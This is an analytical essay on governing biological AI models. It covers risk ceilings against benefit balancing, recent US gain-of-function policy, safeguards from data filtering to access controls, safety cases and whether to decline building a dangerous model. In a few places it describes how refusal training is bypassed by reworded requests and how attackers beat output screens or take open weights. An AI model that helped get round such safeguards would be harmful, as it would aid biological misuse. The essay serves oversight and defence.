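The example weighs expected benefit against expected harm. Hanke and colleagues similarly propose combining risk and benefit scores into one assessment. The 2024 United States policy on risky laboratory research also required the benefits to justify the pandemic risk, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The alternative is a fixed ceiling on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding.

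The United States moved towards a ceiling in July 2026, when it replaced its 2024 policy with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as research that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily, with significant negative consequences for society. Its stated purpose is to stop research that should not go ahead "in any circumstance". However, a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible contributions to medical countermeasures against those consequences, so benefits can still influence which research is banned. The ban also excludes most purely computational work, including the development of models, so it is a precedent for a ceiling on AI models but does not impose one.

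The main argument for balancing is that refusing a benefit can also lead to deaths. If a model would speed up a vaccine that saves many more people than misuse of the model would be expected to kill, those people could die of the disease under a ceiling on risk. Someone equally exposed to both dangers would presumably want whichever decision made their own death less likely. Infectious disease experts have raised a related concern about the American ban, warning that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for future outbreaks (*Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, Infection Control Today, August 2026).

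Supporters of a ceiling can reply that balancing benefits against risks is only as reliable as the estimates, and that a developer who cannot reduce a risk can promise more benefit instead. A ceiling rules out a model whose risk is too high, whatever benefit its developer promises. Small risks also add up. If 100 models each independently add a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is about 1%. Each model might pass its own review because its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. But if society could not recover from the catastrophe, it would also lose all the benefits it expected afterwards, and reviewers looking at one model's yearly figures can easily miss that loss.

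Suppose reviewers in the worked example set a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 on the yearly chance of catastrophe after safeguards. If the safeguards work by making catastrophe less likely, they reduce the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000, and the model passes. If the chance before safeguards were really 1 in 1,000, the remaining chance would be 1 in 20,000. The model would then fail even with 1,000 units of benefit, although balancing would allow it because the expected harm is only 50 units.

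A ceiling alone would also let through the model that adds 2 units of benefit and 5 of expected harm. It seems better to apply the ceiling first and then weigh the benefits and harms of the models that pass. Reviewers would still need to estimate the probability to tell whether a model exceeds the ceiling. The American policy partly avoids this by banning a type of research instead of setting a numerical limit, but reviewers must still judge whether a project has a substantial risk of a prohibited outcome.

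### Whether reviewers can know the benefits in advance

Some scientists object that nobody can foresee the benefits of basic research. Requiring a near-term application seems to especially disadvantage broad biological foundation models, since users may find many of their applications after release. Greene and Casagrande accept that experts are poor at predicting how technology will develop, and that research needs the right economic and political conditions to improve anyone's health.

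Estimating the most that a project could achieve avoids some of the difficulty of weighing its benefits. For instance, research meant to protect people from H5N1 influenza can at most prevent all the harm that H5N1 would otherwise cause. A flowchart based on this idea has six yes-or-no questions that reviewers can answer from the proposal without specialist knowledge. A project's benefits count as more certain if the pathogen already circulates among people or domestic animals, and if the variants under study exist in nature or are likely to evolve. Work on countermeasures also counts in a project's favor. By this reasoning, a model that forecasts changes in seasonal influenza would rank above one that designs viruses unlike any in nature, unless the designs served as countermeasures.

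An upper limit on a project's benefit is more useful for rejecting the project than for approving it. Greene and Casagrande cite Esvelt's argument that research to predict which animal viruses will infect people carries plausible risks greater than the benefit of preventing every future animal-to-human infection. If he is right, reviewers can reject such research without settling how well it works. But when the upper limit is high, reviewers still don't know how much of the benefit a project will deliver. Greene and Casagrande consider only public health benefits, and want reviewers to assess a project's contribution to scientific knowledge separately.

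The objection does not rule out review. Unforeseen uses of a model can be harmful as well as beneficial, so uncertainty alone is no reason to assume that the benefits will outweigh the harms. Most basic research would also never be reviewed, because few biological models should trigger a review.

Developers may also overstate benefits. Hanke and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest could lead review bodies to do the same, and that reviewers inside a company might put its commercial interests first. Outside experts may disagree about the benefits too. In October 2013, a letter on behalf of the European Society for Virology urged the president of the European Commission not to prohibit dual-use research, because of its potential benefits. *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* recounts that another letter two months later, on behalf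 of the Foundation for Vaccine Research, disputed many of those benefits. Independent reviewers would have specific claims to check if developers named an application, gave a date for it and compared the model with existing methods, though this would not remove the developers' bias.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A single total for benefit and harm doesn't show who receives each. A model benefits its developer and the patients who can afford the resulting medicines, but a pandemic could reach people who gained nothing. Greene and Casagrande note that the benefits of pathogen research spread unevenly across the world. For their upper limit, they assume that the research protects everyone, which simplifies the comparison but doesn't remove the unfairness.

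People also disagree about what the benefits and risks are. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes interviews and laboratory observations by Bezuidenhout, who found that scientists in sub-Saharan Africa regarded dual-use risks as hypothetical. They worried more about inadequate waste disposal in local laboratories, and valued research for addressing disease in the near term. Reviewers drawn only from wealthy countries could therefore undervalue a model that scientists elsewhere want. Reviewers drawn only from the research community might instead undervalue protecting the public. The Center for Health Security (2023) warned the United States government that it might do the same by asking mainly how new rules would burden scientists and institutions.

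This uneven distribution strengthens the case for a ceiling. Someone who gains nothing from a model has little reason to accept a serious risk just because others gain a great deal, and nobody can compensate those who die. Reviewers who prefer balancing could give extra weight to harms to people who do not benefit, but they would have to choose that weight themselves, because none of the indicators that Hanke and colleagues take from RAND's tool measures who receives the benefit.

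## When safeguards are inadequate

Even a model that greatly enables misuse and brings few benefits passes the rule proposed by Hanke and colleagues if some safeguard would be adequate. They do not define "adequate" either. It is best read as meaning that the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguard in place, is tolerable for a stated form of release and a stated kind of attacker. Calling a safeguard adequate means little without those details, because a filter that stops a curious student on a website may not slow down a skilled group that has downloaded the model.

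Hanke and colleagues count restricted access as a safeguard, so a model can satisfy the rule even if it would be too dangerous to post online.

### Leaving data out of training

Developers of large biological models have mostly relied on data filtering. Before training, they remove the data from which the model would learn a dangerous ability. This is fairly easy for them, since databases already label many sequences by organism. Filtering is harder for language models, because the developer has to classify every piece of text as harmless or harmful. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect this classification to be expensive and somewhat inaccurate.

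The best-known models trained without some viral data are ESM3-open, the downloadable version of ESM3, and the genomic models Evo 1 and Evo 2. ESM3-open became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins. Evo 1 and Evo 2 showed a similar pattern. But nobody has published an otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses, so it is unclear how much of its weakness on viruses comes from leaving them out.

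Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for another family of models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained filtered and unfiltered versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (weights), and compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. At the largest size, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation between prediction and measurement by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it unchanged for other proteins.

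The filter reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, without slowing their improvement on other proteins. This is encouraging for anyone worried about the next generation of models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, but the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

Developers may need to remove only a little training data. For the 650-million-parameter model, a filter covering only viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the training entries. A filter covering all viruses and closely related proteins removed 4.8%, about 42 times as much, but reduced performance on viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much. Performance dropped mainly on the virus families the team had removed, so researchers working on other viruses would keep most of the capability they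 need.

These results have several limitations. Retroviruses accounted for most of the drop in skill at predicting mutations, and some other families showed almost none. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins to begin with. Their tests measure predictive skill, and nobody has worked out how much a given drop in that skill reduces danger.

A filtered model may also keep abilities that its developers expected it to lose. *ViroBench* (2026) tested genomic models on classifying viruses by type and by host, which is much simpler than designing a virus. The largest version of Evo 2 rivalled or beat models specialised for viruses. Another model, AIDO.DNA, was competitive even though its training data contained no viral sequences, possibly because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of old viruses.

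Filtering training data is still the most durable safeguard that developers know how to build into a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models trained on filtered text withstood more tampering than earlier studies had applied. But later fine-tuning can restore some of the removed abilities in ESM-2, as Black and colleagues found for Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the model or to the data that was filtered out.

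### Suppressing an ability during or after training

A developer can also keep the data and change how the model learns from it. Likelihood suppression penalises the model during training for learning harmful sequences. The developer has to plan this method in advance and, presumably, assemble examples of what to penalise.

Gradient routing pushes unwanted knowledge into one part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. It should tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because the model tends to store harmful material in that part even when someone has labelled it harmless. One training run could also produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Shah and colleagues caution that the method may greatly reduce general ability.

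Unlearning alters a finished model's weights to remove an ability, so it suits a developer who discovers the ability only in testing. Ideally, restoring the ability would then be about as hard as creating it from scratch. Researchers dispute whether any current method comes close to this, or whether the methods mostly hide knowledge that remains in the weights. Shah and colleagues still see a use for unlearning in closed models, whose users cannot access the weights to restore the knowledge. But legitimate users lose the ability too. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists trying to combat disease.

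Developers of language models usually leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. They can do this late in development and fairly cheaply, but the effect is shallow, and users keep finding wordings that get past it. Developers respond by searching for such wordings and training the model against them. Shah and colleagues doubt that this will ever make a model fully robust. They point to image classifiers, where researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on a comparable weakness over a decade without solving it.

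The amount of refusal training varies widely. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from 10 developers on dangerous biology questions. The share of questions refused ranged from less than 10% to almost all, and every open-weight model refused less than half. A higher refusal rate is not always better, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

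### Screening, withholding and checking users

The remaining safeguards screen the model's inputs and outputs without changing its abilities. The developers of the AlphaFold Server, a website that predicts protein structures, have explored blocking a small number of viral protein sequences. A developer can also compare a model's outputs with sequences known to be harmful and withhold any that are too similar.

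For general-purpose models, Shah and colleagues describe a layered version of this. A fast, low-compute detector checks every exchange, sometimes by reading the model's internal activity instead of its words. It passes doubtful cases to a slower, more capable model, and people can review the hardest ones. Each method tends to miss different things, so together they should catch more than any one alone, though researchers don't yet know how much more. When a check finds a problem, the developer can block the answer, have another model rewrite it, or route the conversation to a weaker model.

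A developer can add screening after training and update it as attackers change tactics. But screening requires the developer to host the model, accept false alarms and delays, and monitor its users, some of whom will reasonably object.

A simpler option is to withhold the weights, the training data or the code, or to leave the most sensitive details out of the published paper. Hanke and colleagues consider this less demanding than running an access scheme, which matters for a university laboratory. The main drawback is that other scientists cannot easily check or build on the work. The developer must also prevent leaks of the withheld material. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta gave its Llama model to researchers on request, and that it appeared online a week later. Shah and colleagues want companies to limit the number of employees who can access the weights, give each of them access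 only for as long as they need it, and eventually keep the weights encrypted even while the model is running.

Access controls let a developer offer a dangerous ability only to people it has reason to trust. They can be the least wasteful option, because vetted scientists keep an ability that filtering or unlearning would take from everyone. However, somebody has to pay for the hosting and vetting.

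| Safeguard | When the developer must decide | Main cost | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before training | Weaker performance on the excluded subjects | Survives, but fine-tuning can undo part of it |
| Likelihood suppression or gradient routing | Before training | Extra work in training; possible loss of general ability | Less tested than filtering |
| Unlearning | Before release | Legitimate users lose the ability too | Weak |
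| Refusal training | Before release | Some refusals of harmless requests | Weak |
| Screening of inputs and outputs | At any time while the developer hosts the model | Hosting, false alarms, delay, loss of privacy | Users can remove it |
| Withholding weights or methods | Before publication | Others cannot easily check or build on the work | Weights are already out; withheld data or methods may still slow modification |
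| Access controls | Before release, with room to tighten later | Hosting and vetting; some legitimate users miss out | Fail once copies circulate |

The table shows a practical reason to review a model early. The safeguards most likely to survive open release are the ones a developer has to choose before training. If a developer who wants to publish the weights first considers misuse when writing up the results, it is too late to use those safeguards.

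### How often developers use any of them

The figure of fewer than 1.5% that Hanke and colleagues cite comes from *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI searched the literature for biology-related models released since September 2024, using language models to sort through about 34,000 papers, and found 1,196 models. Of these, 3.2% had at least one documented safeguard. The 1,196 included frontier language models such as GPT-5.2, and 95% of those had safeguards. Among the rest, which were built for biology, the share was 1.4%.

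By that count, only about 17 specialised biological models had any safeguard. Around two-thirds of them had safety techniques applied after training, and about a third were trained on filtered data. Requests or outputs were screened for 6%, or one model.

Most biological models pose no substantial risk and need no safeguard, so a low overall figure is not alarming by itself. It is more worrying that developers rarely check for risk. Only 2.5% of the models came with a documented risk assessment, and most of those were frontier language models. Epoch AI worked from published papers, so it would have missed anything developers did but didn't report. But it also counted every safeguard it found without checking whether they worked, and some would be easy to remove.

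There is some sign that developers are more cautious with more capable models. An earlier survey, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models but noted that the most capable ones, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. Developers of large models also influence what others build. About one in five models in the newer survey was a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and 58 of them started from ESM-2. Filtering the training data for one popular model could therefore affect dozens of later models, unless the developers of those later models put the missing data back.

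### Arguing that the remaining risk is tolerable

A developer can use a safety case to argue that its safeguards are adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Shah and colleagues take this definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence and describe two kinds of safety case for misuse.

An inability case is an argument that a model could not help anyone cause severe harm and so needs no special safeguards. The developer first works out how an attacker might use the model and what abilities the model would need. It then tests the model on safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. The result is valid only if evaluators disable the model's refusals and other safeguards and try as hard as a motivated attacker would to get its best performance. They can never be sure they have tried hard enough, because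 someone may later find a better technique. For instance, adding tools and step-by-step reasoning improved results on one test of hacking skill by up to 20 times.

When a model does have the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards make it safe enough. Suppose the argument depends on a classifier that detects questions about a particular step in making a biological weapon. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, looks for requests the classifier misses. If it finds any, the developer must either fix the classifier or show that the argument holds without it. Shah and colleagues would give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or deliberately loosened settings, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make. They also want the team to be independent of the people who built the safeguards, so that it is less likely to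 share their blind spots.

An argument that a model's safeguards are adequate has to cover every way an attacker could use its dangerous abilities. The attacker might ask the model directly, misuse a service that lets customers fine-tune it, or steal the weights and avoid all the developer's checks.

The weak point is the last step, estimating the probability of catastrophe. Red-teaming can show how hard it is to get a dangerous answer out of a model, but nobody has a good method for turning that into the probability a reviewer needs to apply a numerical risk ceiling. How much a failed attack shows also depends on how skilled the attackers were. To make a safety case, a developer must at least write down its assumptions, which outsiders can then challenge one at a time.

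Before a model is trained, reviewers can't test its safeguards by attacking them, so they have to rely on if-then commitments. In Hanke and colleagues' example, a developer promises to offer a model only through managed access if tests show it can predict viable, high-fitness variants of viruses outside its training data. Such promises won't help if even the strictest form of access the developer can realistically run would leave too much risk.

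### One screen, two forms of release

Suppose a protein-design model comes with a screen that compares each design with a library of hazardous sequences and misses one dangerous design in twenty. The miss rate is invented, and the example assumes that misses are independent.

When a model is served through an API, the developer suspends an account the first time the screen catches a dangerous design. An attacker with one account must therefore get past the screen on the first attempt, which has a 5% chance of working. If the developer never looked at the alerts, the same attacker could make 20 attempts and would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Much of the protection therefore comes from suspending accounts that trigger the screen. It also depends on knowing who the users are, since an attacker who opens ten accounts under false names gets ten first attempts and a 40% chance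 of success.

If the developer instead publishes the weights and includes the same screen in the download, an attacker can run the model without the screen, and the developer has no account to suspend. The chance of obtaining the design rises to 100%, whatever the screen's error rate, assuming that the model can produce the design.

Whether 5% is low enough depends on how many people would try and how much harm a design would do. The figure also applies only to the attacker in the example. A state intelligence service that could steal the weights would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded them, so a developer worried about states would need strong security as well as a good screen.

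### Defences outside the model

A design on a computer has not hurt anyone yet, so some people conclude that a weak safeguard may be good enough if the world has other protections against what comes next. Bernardi and colleagues divide these protections into three groups. Avoidance makes misuse harder or costlier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when one does. They suggest, for example, protecting a power grid from attacks with better intrusion detection, networks for sharing threat information, and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair.

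The main argument for defences outside the model, such as repairing a power grid's software, is that control over models will weaken with time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. Restricting one developer does little once dozens of others can build the same thing, but a repaired grid is safer against all of their models. Such repairs also take nothing away from the models' legitimate users.

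In biology, the defence closest to the model is DNA synthesis screening. Most leading companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences, and staff review near matches. Suppose this screening would stop nine in ten of the dangerous designs in the example above. The attacker with one API account would then have a 0.5% chance of obtaining the DNA, and the attacker with the downloaded model a 10% chance. If reviewers would tolerate a 1% chance, screening makes an inadequate safeguard adequate for the API, but not for open weights.

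That multiplication works only if the two defences fail independently. The hazardous proteins disguised from DNA screening suggest that a capable design model may defeat both. Suppliers could patch their software against those proteins, which is a point in favour of outside defences. But Hanke and colleagues treat the ability to get round such measures as a capability of concern in its own right. It would make little sense to excuse a model's weak safeguards by citing a defence that the model undermines. Screening also wouldn't stop a state laboratory that can make its own DNA and so never has to place an order.

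Software patching has similar strengths and limits. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers exploit them, working with companies such as power utilities. A repaired flaw is useless to an attacker, however good the attacker's model is. But patching protects only the systems whose operators install the repair, and if a model is released before they do, attackers can use it against systems that still have the flaw.

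Restricting data is another outside defence, and the one most closely linked to open release. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that publishing a filtered model is less worrying if researchers control the data someone would need to restore a dangerous ability. Maiwald and colleagues' results support this, since their models became good at a family of viruses only after learning from that family. But much of the relevant data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal focuses on newly created data, so it would do more for future models that depend on new laboratory measurements than for those that can learn from existing sequences.

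Outside defences can therefore make a weak safeguard sufficient, but reviewers should count only defences that already work against the attacker they are worried about and that the model would not help to defeat. Early detection of a pandemic, for instance through genetic sequencing of wastewater, deserves some credit by this standard, although it only limits an outbreak that has already begun. A developer running an API can also rely on outside defences more safely than one that publishes weights, because it can tighten its own checks the same day if, for example, DNA screening turns out to be weaker than expected. A developer that has published weights can only hope that the DNA suppliers improve their screening.

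## The test for not building a model at all

Hanke and colleagues put the option of not building a model at the end of a five-part review that takes place before training. Reviewers reach this option only after they have scored the model's risks and benefits and found that every milder measure would leave too much risk.

### The five parts of the review

Either an expected capability of concern or sensitive training data, meaning anything above level 0 of the Biosecurity Data Levels, triggers the review. The trigger has to cover every model that would pose a substantial risk without delaying the many that would not.

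Reviewers then assess the model's risks and benefits separately and combine the two scores into one, also weighing anything they cannot quantify. If the risks outweigh the benefits, they recommend safeguards in proportion to the risk, hoping to reverse that result. These range from leaving out some training data to letting only trusted institutions develop and use the model. Reviewers can recommend that nobody develop the model if it would make misuse much easier, it has few benefits, and no safeguard would be adequate.

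The procedure could count the same safeguard twice. Hanke and colleagues would lower the risk score when a developer intends to add safeguards, and then have reviewers consider safeguards again after the scoring. A promise to screen users' requests could therefore be a reason both to call the model less dangerous and to think the danger is under control. Reviewers could avoid this by first scoring the model without any safeguards and using that score to decide whether it is highly misuse-enabling.

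Nobody has yet said what combined score is too high, so two competent panels could both follow the procedure and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Until expert groups set numerical thresholds, reviewers could start with rougher criteria. Hanke and colleagues suggest trying the review on invented cases or past models to see what it would have changed. Reviewers of laboratory research have a similar problem. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges American agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria for the experiments they must now refuse to fund.

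### Who would start a review and run it

At a university, the principal investigator (the scientist leading the project) would flag the need for a review, and an institutional review board would help carry it out. Public and private funders would start a review themselves if they noticed a risky model in a grant application. A company would need an ethics board and written guidelines on when a review is required.

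Any of these reviewers could do the review badly. A principal investigator may keep quiet if a review would cost money or endanger future grants, and a company's board may not want to delay a product. Funders are more independent but often lack the expertise, because few people know enough about all three of AI, biosecurity and national security. Officials who hold relevant classified information have few ways to share it with any of these reviewers.

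Hanke and colleagues propose that reviews start as voluntary and become compulsory if they prove useful and practical. Until then, developers can ignore a recommendation not to build, and those who ask for a review are probably the ones who least need it. Funders have more power, since many academic projects cannot go ahead without a grant. Several funders have already promised, under a compact run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, to review biosecurity risks before funding research, although the guidance for these reviews did not yet cover computational work. Funders cannot stop a company that pays for its own training.

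### The precedent in American research policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) had already asked institutions to weigh the risks and benefits of work on some computational models, whoever paid for it, "to determine if the research should be conducted". This voluntary guidance covered models that could directly enable someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or a new biological agent or toxin. The policy was mainly about laboratory experiments. For the laboratory research it covered, an institution could ask the funding agency for advice if it thought the only workable way to reduce the risk was not to do the research, or not to publish it.

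The policy was stricter about the most dangerous laboratory work. A federal agency could fund a Category 2 project, one that might create or enhance a pandemic pathogen, only if the project met all seven criteria, including that no feasible, equally effective method posed less risk. Under Hanke and colleagues' rule, reviewers recommend against a model only if it does badly on danger, benefits and safeguards all at once, so they would have to justify refusing a dangerous model rather than approving it.

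The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave them 120 days, but they approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

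The new policy is stricter about experiments and more lenient about models. The U.S. Government says the dangerous gain-of-function research it will no longer fund poses the highest risks to society "without commensurate benefits". That resembles two of the three conditions in Hanke and colleagues' rule, but under the policy, better safeguards cannot make a banned experiment permissible. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban must submit a plan to reduce the risk, and the plan must change the experiment so that the banned result does not occur, not just make that result safer to produce.

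The ban's exemption for building models does not apply to work that involves an "entity of concern", meaning a foreign country, institution or person on an American list. If a laboratory later plans to make something that a model designed, the policy covers that work. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to monitor AI in biology through a group from several agencies. The policy does not say that this group can stop a model. The 2024 advice to ask whether a model should be built lapsed with the policy that contained it.

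Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up an independent body to review borderline experiments and until 17 November to issue guidance. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own panels. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main American funder of medical research, said in July that the agency was still working on implementation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned date. Until the guidance and the reviews are in place, the 2025 order still suspends federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban does not cover privately funded research. On 17 November, a summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described possible rules for that research as something a working group would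 explore.

Under the new policy, research "has the potential" for a bad outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with more than trivial likelihood. They don't need to be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Reviewers could read "reasonably anticipated" the same way when they ask what a proposed model would be able to do.

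### One model in four variants

Suppose a university group proposes a model that would predict which changes help a family of animal viruses spread between people. The model's stated purpose is a capability of concern, so it triggers a review. No existing tool can do the same, and this one would work on many viruses, so reviewers judge that it would greatly enable misuse. Its benefits are few, because health agencies could get nearly the same warnings just as quickly from their existing surveillance.

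The reviewers then look for a safeguard. Filtering the training data would remove the one ability the group wants. The university cannot protect the weights against theft, and no institution with better security is willing to take on the project. The reviewers therefore recommend not building the model.

The other three variants each change one of these conditions and keep the rest.

| Variant | Highly misuse-enabling | Few benefits | No adequate safeguard | Result |
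|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recommend not building |
| A free model already makes equally good predictions | No | Yes | Yes | No case for refusal on grounds of misuse |
| An outbreak makes the predictions urgent | Yes | No | Yes | The rule does not settle it |
| A secure laboratory agrees to train and keep the model | Yes | Yes | No | Restricted development is possible |

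If a free model already makes equally good predictions, a new one would add almost no risk of misuse, but a funder may still turn it down because it would also add almost no benefit. Both are judged against what is already available, so someone else's release can reduce them without any change to the proposal.

If a secure laboratory agrees to take the project, outsiders could send the laboratory a virus found in nature and get back only a rating of how worrying the virus is. Under the last-resort rule, reviewers would then no longer recommend refusal. But they may still conclude from the combined assessment of risk and benefit that the project is not worth doing, since its benefits are few and some risk of theft remains. Hanke and colleagues do not say what reviewers should recommend in that case.

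### Large benefits and no adequate safeguard

The outbreak variant exposes a gap in the rule. Hanke and colleagues join the three conditions with "and", so a model that is extremely dangerous and impossible to safeguard does not meet them if it would also do a great deal of good. The combined score might still show that the risks dominate, but the recommended response is to add safeguards, and none would be adequate here.

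The best reason to refuse is that the benefits are usually still available later, while releasing a dangerous model cannot be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring 100 units of benefit and 80 units of expected harm a year. In two years, researchers will have a safeguard that removes 90% of the harm, but nobody can add it to copies already released. Publishing the model now brings a net gain of 20 units a year indefinitely. Waiting gives up 40 units over the two years, after which the safeguarded model brings a net gain of 92 units a year. The extra 72 units a year would make up for the delay within seven months. Waiting can be the better choice even for a model whose benefits exceed its harms, provided that the safeguard does arrive and nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

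The case against refusing to build a model is strongest when delay would forfeit much of the benefit. In an outbreak, most of the people a better vaccine could save may be dead or immune two years later. Under the 2024 U.S. policy, a department head could exempt all research on a pathogen from review for 180 days if an emergency urgently required it and the benefits exceeded the risks. The U.S. Government now allows only a faster review, within 30 days, for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

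A sensible way to fill the gap is to make "not yet" the default answer for a model that could cause a catastrophe and has no adequate safeguard. Reviewers would state what must change before they reconsider, such as a safeguard passing a particular test. In a real emergency, they could allow the model for the smallest possible group of users. That exception is risky because a developer under pressure will be tempted to claim an emergency, and a model built during an emergency will still exist after it ends.

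### The argument for refusal, premise by premise

In the original proposal all three conditions hold, and refusal looks obviously right. The reasoning behind it nevertheless depends on four premises:

1. Reviewers can tell before training that the model would be very dangerous.
2. No safeguard would reduce the risk to a tolerable level.
3. The expected harm from misuse is greater than the benefit the model would add.
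4. Refusing to build the model would prevent a meaningful part of that harm.

The premise that reviewers can foresee the danger is fairly secure for a model with a single declared purpose, but much less so for a broad foundation model. Some experts doubt that any computer model could be dangerous enough to forbid. When Walsh and Gronvall asked virologists whether any experiments should be off-limits on a computer, almost all of them said no. Some argued that the meaningful risk comes from real-world experiments, and that anyone who acted on a model's predictions would have to do laboratory work that is already subject to safety rules. This is a good argument about scientists in regulated laboratories, but someone planning an attack would not submit the work to a safety committee. A few of the virologists thought that some computer experiments made sense only if access was limited to certain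 people, which is closer to Hanke and colleagues' position than a flat no is.

The premise about safeguards is hard to establish because reviewers have to rule out every option on the list. It is also ambiguous, since a national laboratory might be able to protect a model that a university could not. If "no safeguard" means none that this developer can run, reviewers should tell the developer to stop and look for somebody better equipped. The conclusion that nobody should build the model follows only if no institution could keep it safe. Hanke and colleagues seem to intend this stronger meaning, since they list development by trusted institutions as an option to consider before refusal. On that reading, the rule will rarely apply, and mostly to models whose theft or leak would be intolerable even at a small probability.

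Comparing harm and benefit depends on a probability that reviewers could easily get wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large matters a great deal when the model's benefits are moderate, but not much in the original proposal, where the model adds almost nothing and so is hard to justify at any serious level of risk.

The rule leaves out the remaining premise, that refusing to build the model would prevent harm. Hanke and colleagues have reviewers compare a proposed model with existing ones, but not with those that other developers are about to build.

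### Whether someone else will build it

A developer told not to build a dangerous model can reply that refusing achieves nothing because a competitor will soon build the same thing. There is some evidence of how soon this might happen for general-purpose models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

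Suppose that a model would bring 2 units of benefit a month and 10 units of expected harm, and that an equal model will appear four months later whatever this developer does. Building first brings forward four months of benefit and four months of harm. In general,

net effect of building first = (monthly benefit − monthly harm) × months until the equal model arrives

In the example this is (2 − 10) × 4, or a net harm of 32 units. If nobody else would have built the model for five years, the net harm would have been 480 units, fifteen times as much. The competitor makes the decision much less important, but building is still the wrong choice. If the benefit and harm were swapped, refusing to build would be a mistake, because it would give up a net gain of 32 units.

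If a competitor will soon build a similar model, holding back a harmful model prevents less harm, but releasing it would still do more harm than good. The harm prevented can still be large. If a model added a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that killed a million people, a four-month delay would prevent about 333 deaths on average. If the delay were shorter or the risk smaller, a developer that had to give up a great deal to hold back might reasonably decide that the delay isn't worth the sacrifice.

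This result holds only if the competitor's model is as dangerous and as useful as the first developer's, and its developer releases it in the same way. Benefit and harm must also build up at a steady rate, the world must be no better prepared four months later, and the first developer's choice must not affect when the competitor's model arrives.

Relaxing the assumptions can strengthen the case for refusal. If governments use the four months to improve DNA screening or repair important software, the model will do less harm when it arrives. Building first may also show competitors that the project is possible and give them outputs to train on, which would help them build their models sooner.

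A competitor can also weaken the case for not building. If the competitor plans to publish its model's weights, a developer who offers the same ability through a closely monitored service might draw away users and funding and persuade the competitor to drop the project. Building would then reduce the total harm. But the developer would need evidence that the competitor would give up, because the safer model protects nobody from the other one if both are available.

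The four-month figure is only a rough guide. It measures how long open models take to match closed ones, and another company's closed model may get there sooner. Dangerous abilities may also spread more slowly than general ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private tests may overstate it, because testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and some of these companies may run the models badly.

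The four-month figure may also underestimate the lag after a refusal. Every estimate comes from a period in which the leading companies did build their models, so the developers who followed could copy methods that had already worked.

Reviewers can learn little from the estimate about specialised biological models. Many of these are free to download from the start, so there may be no lag. But a model that depends on laboratory measurements that only one group has might not be matched for years. A developer who says that someone else will build the model should have to name the likely competitor, say when its model would be ready, and explain where it would get the data.

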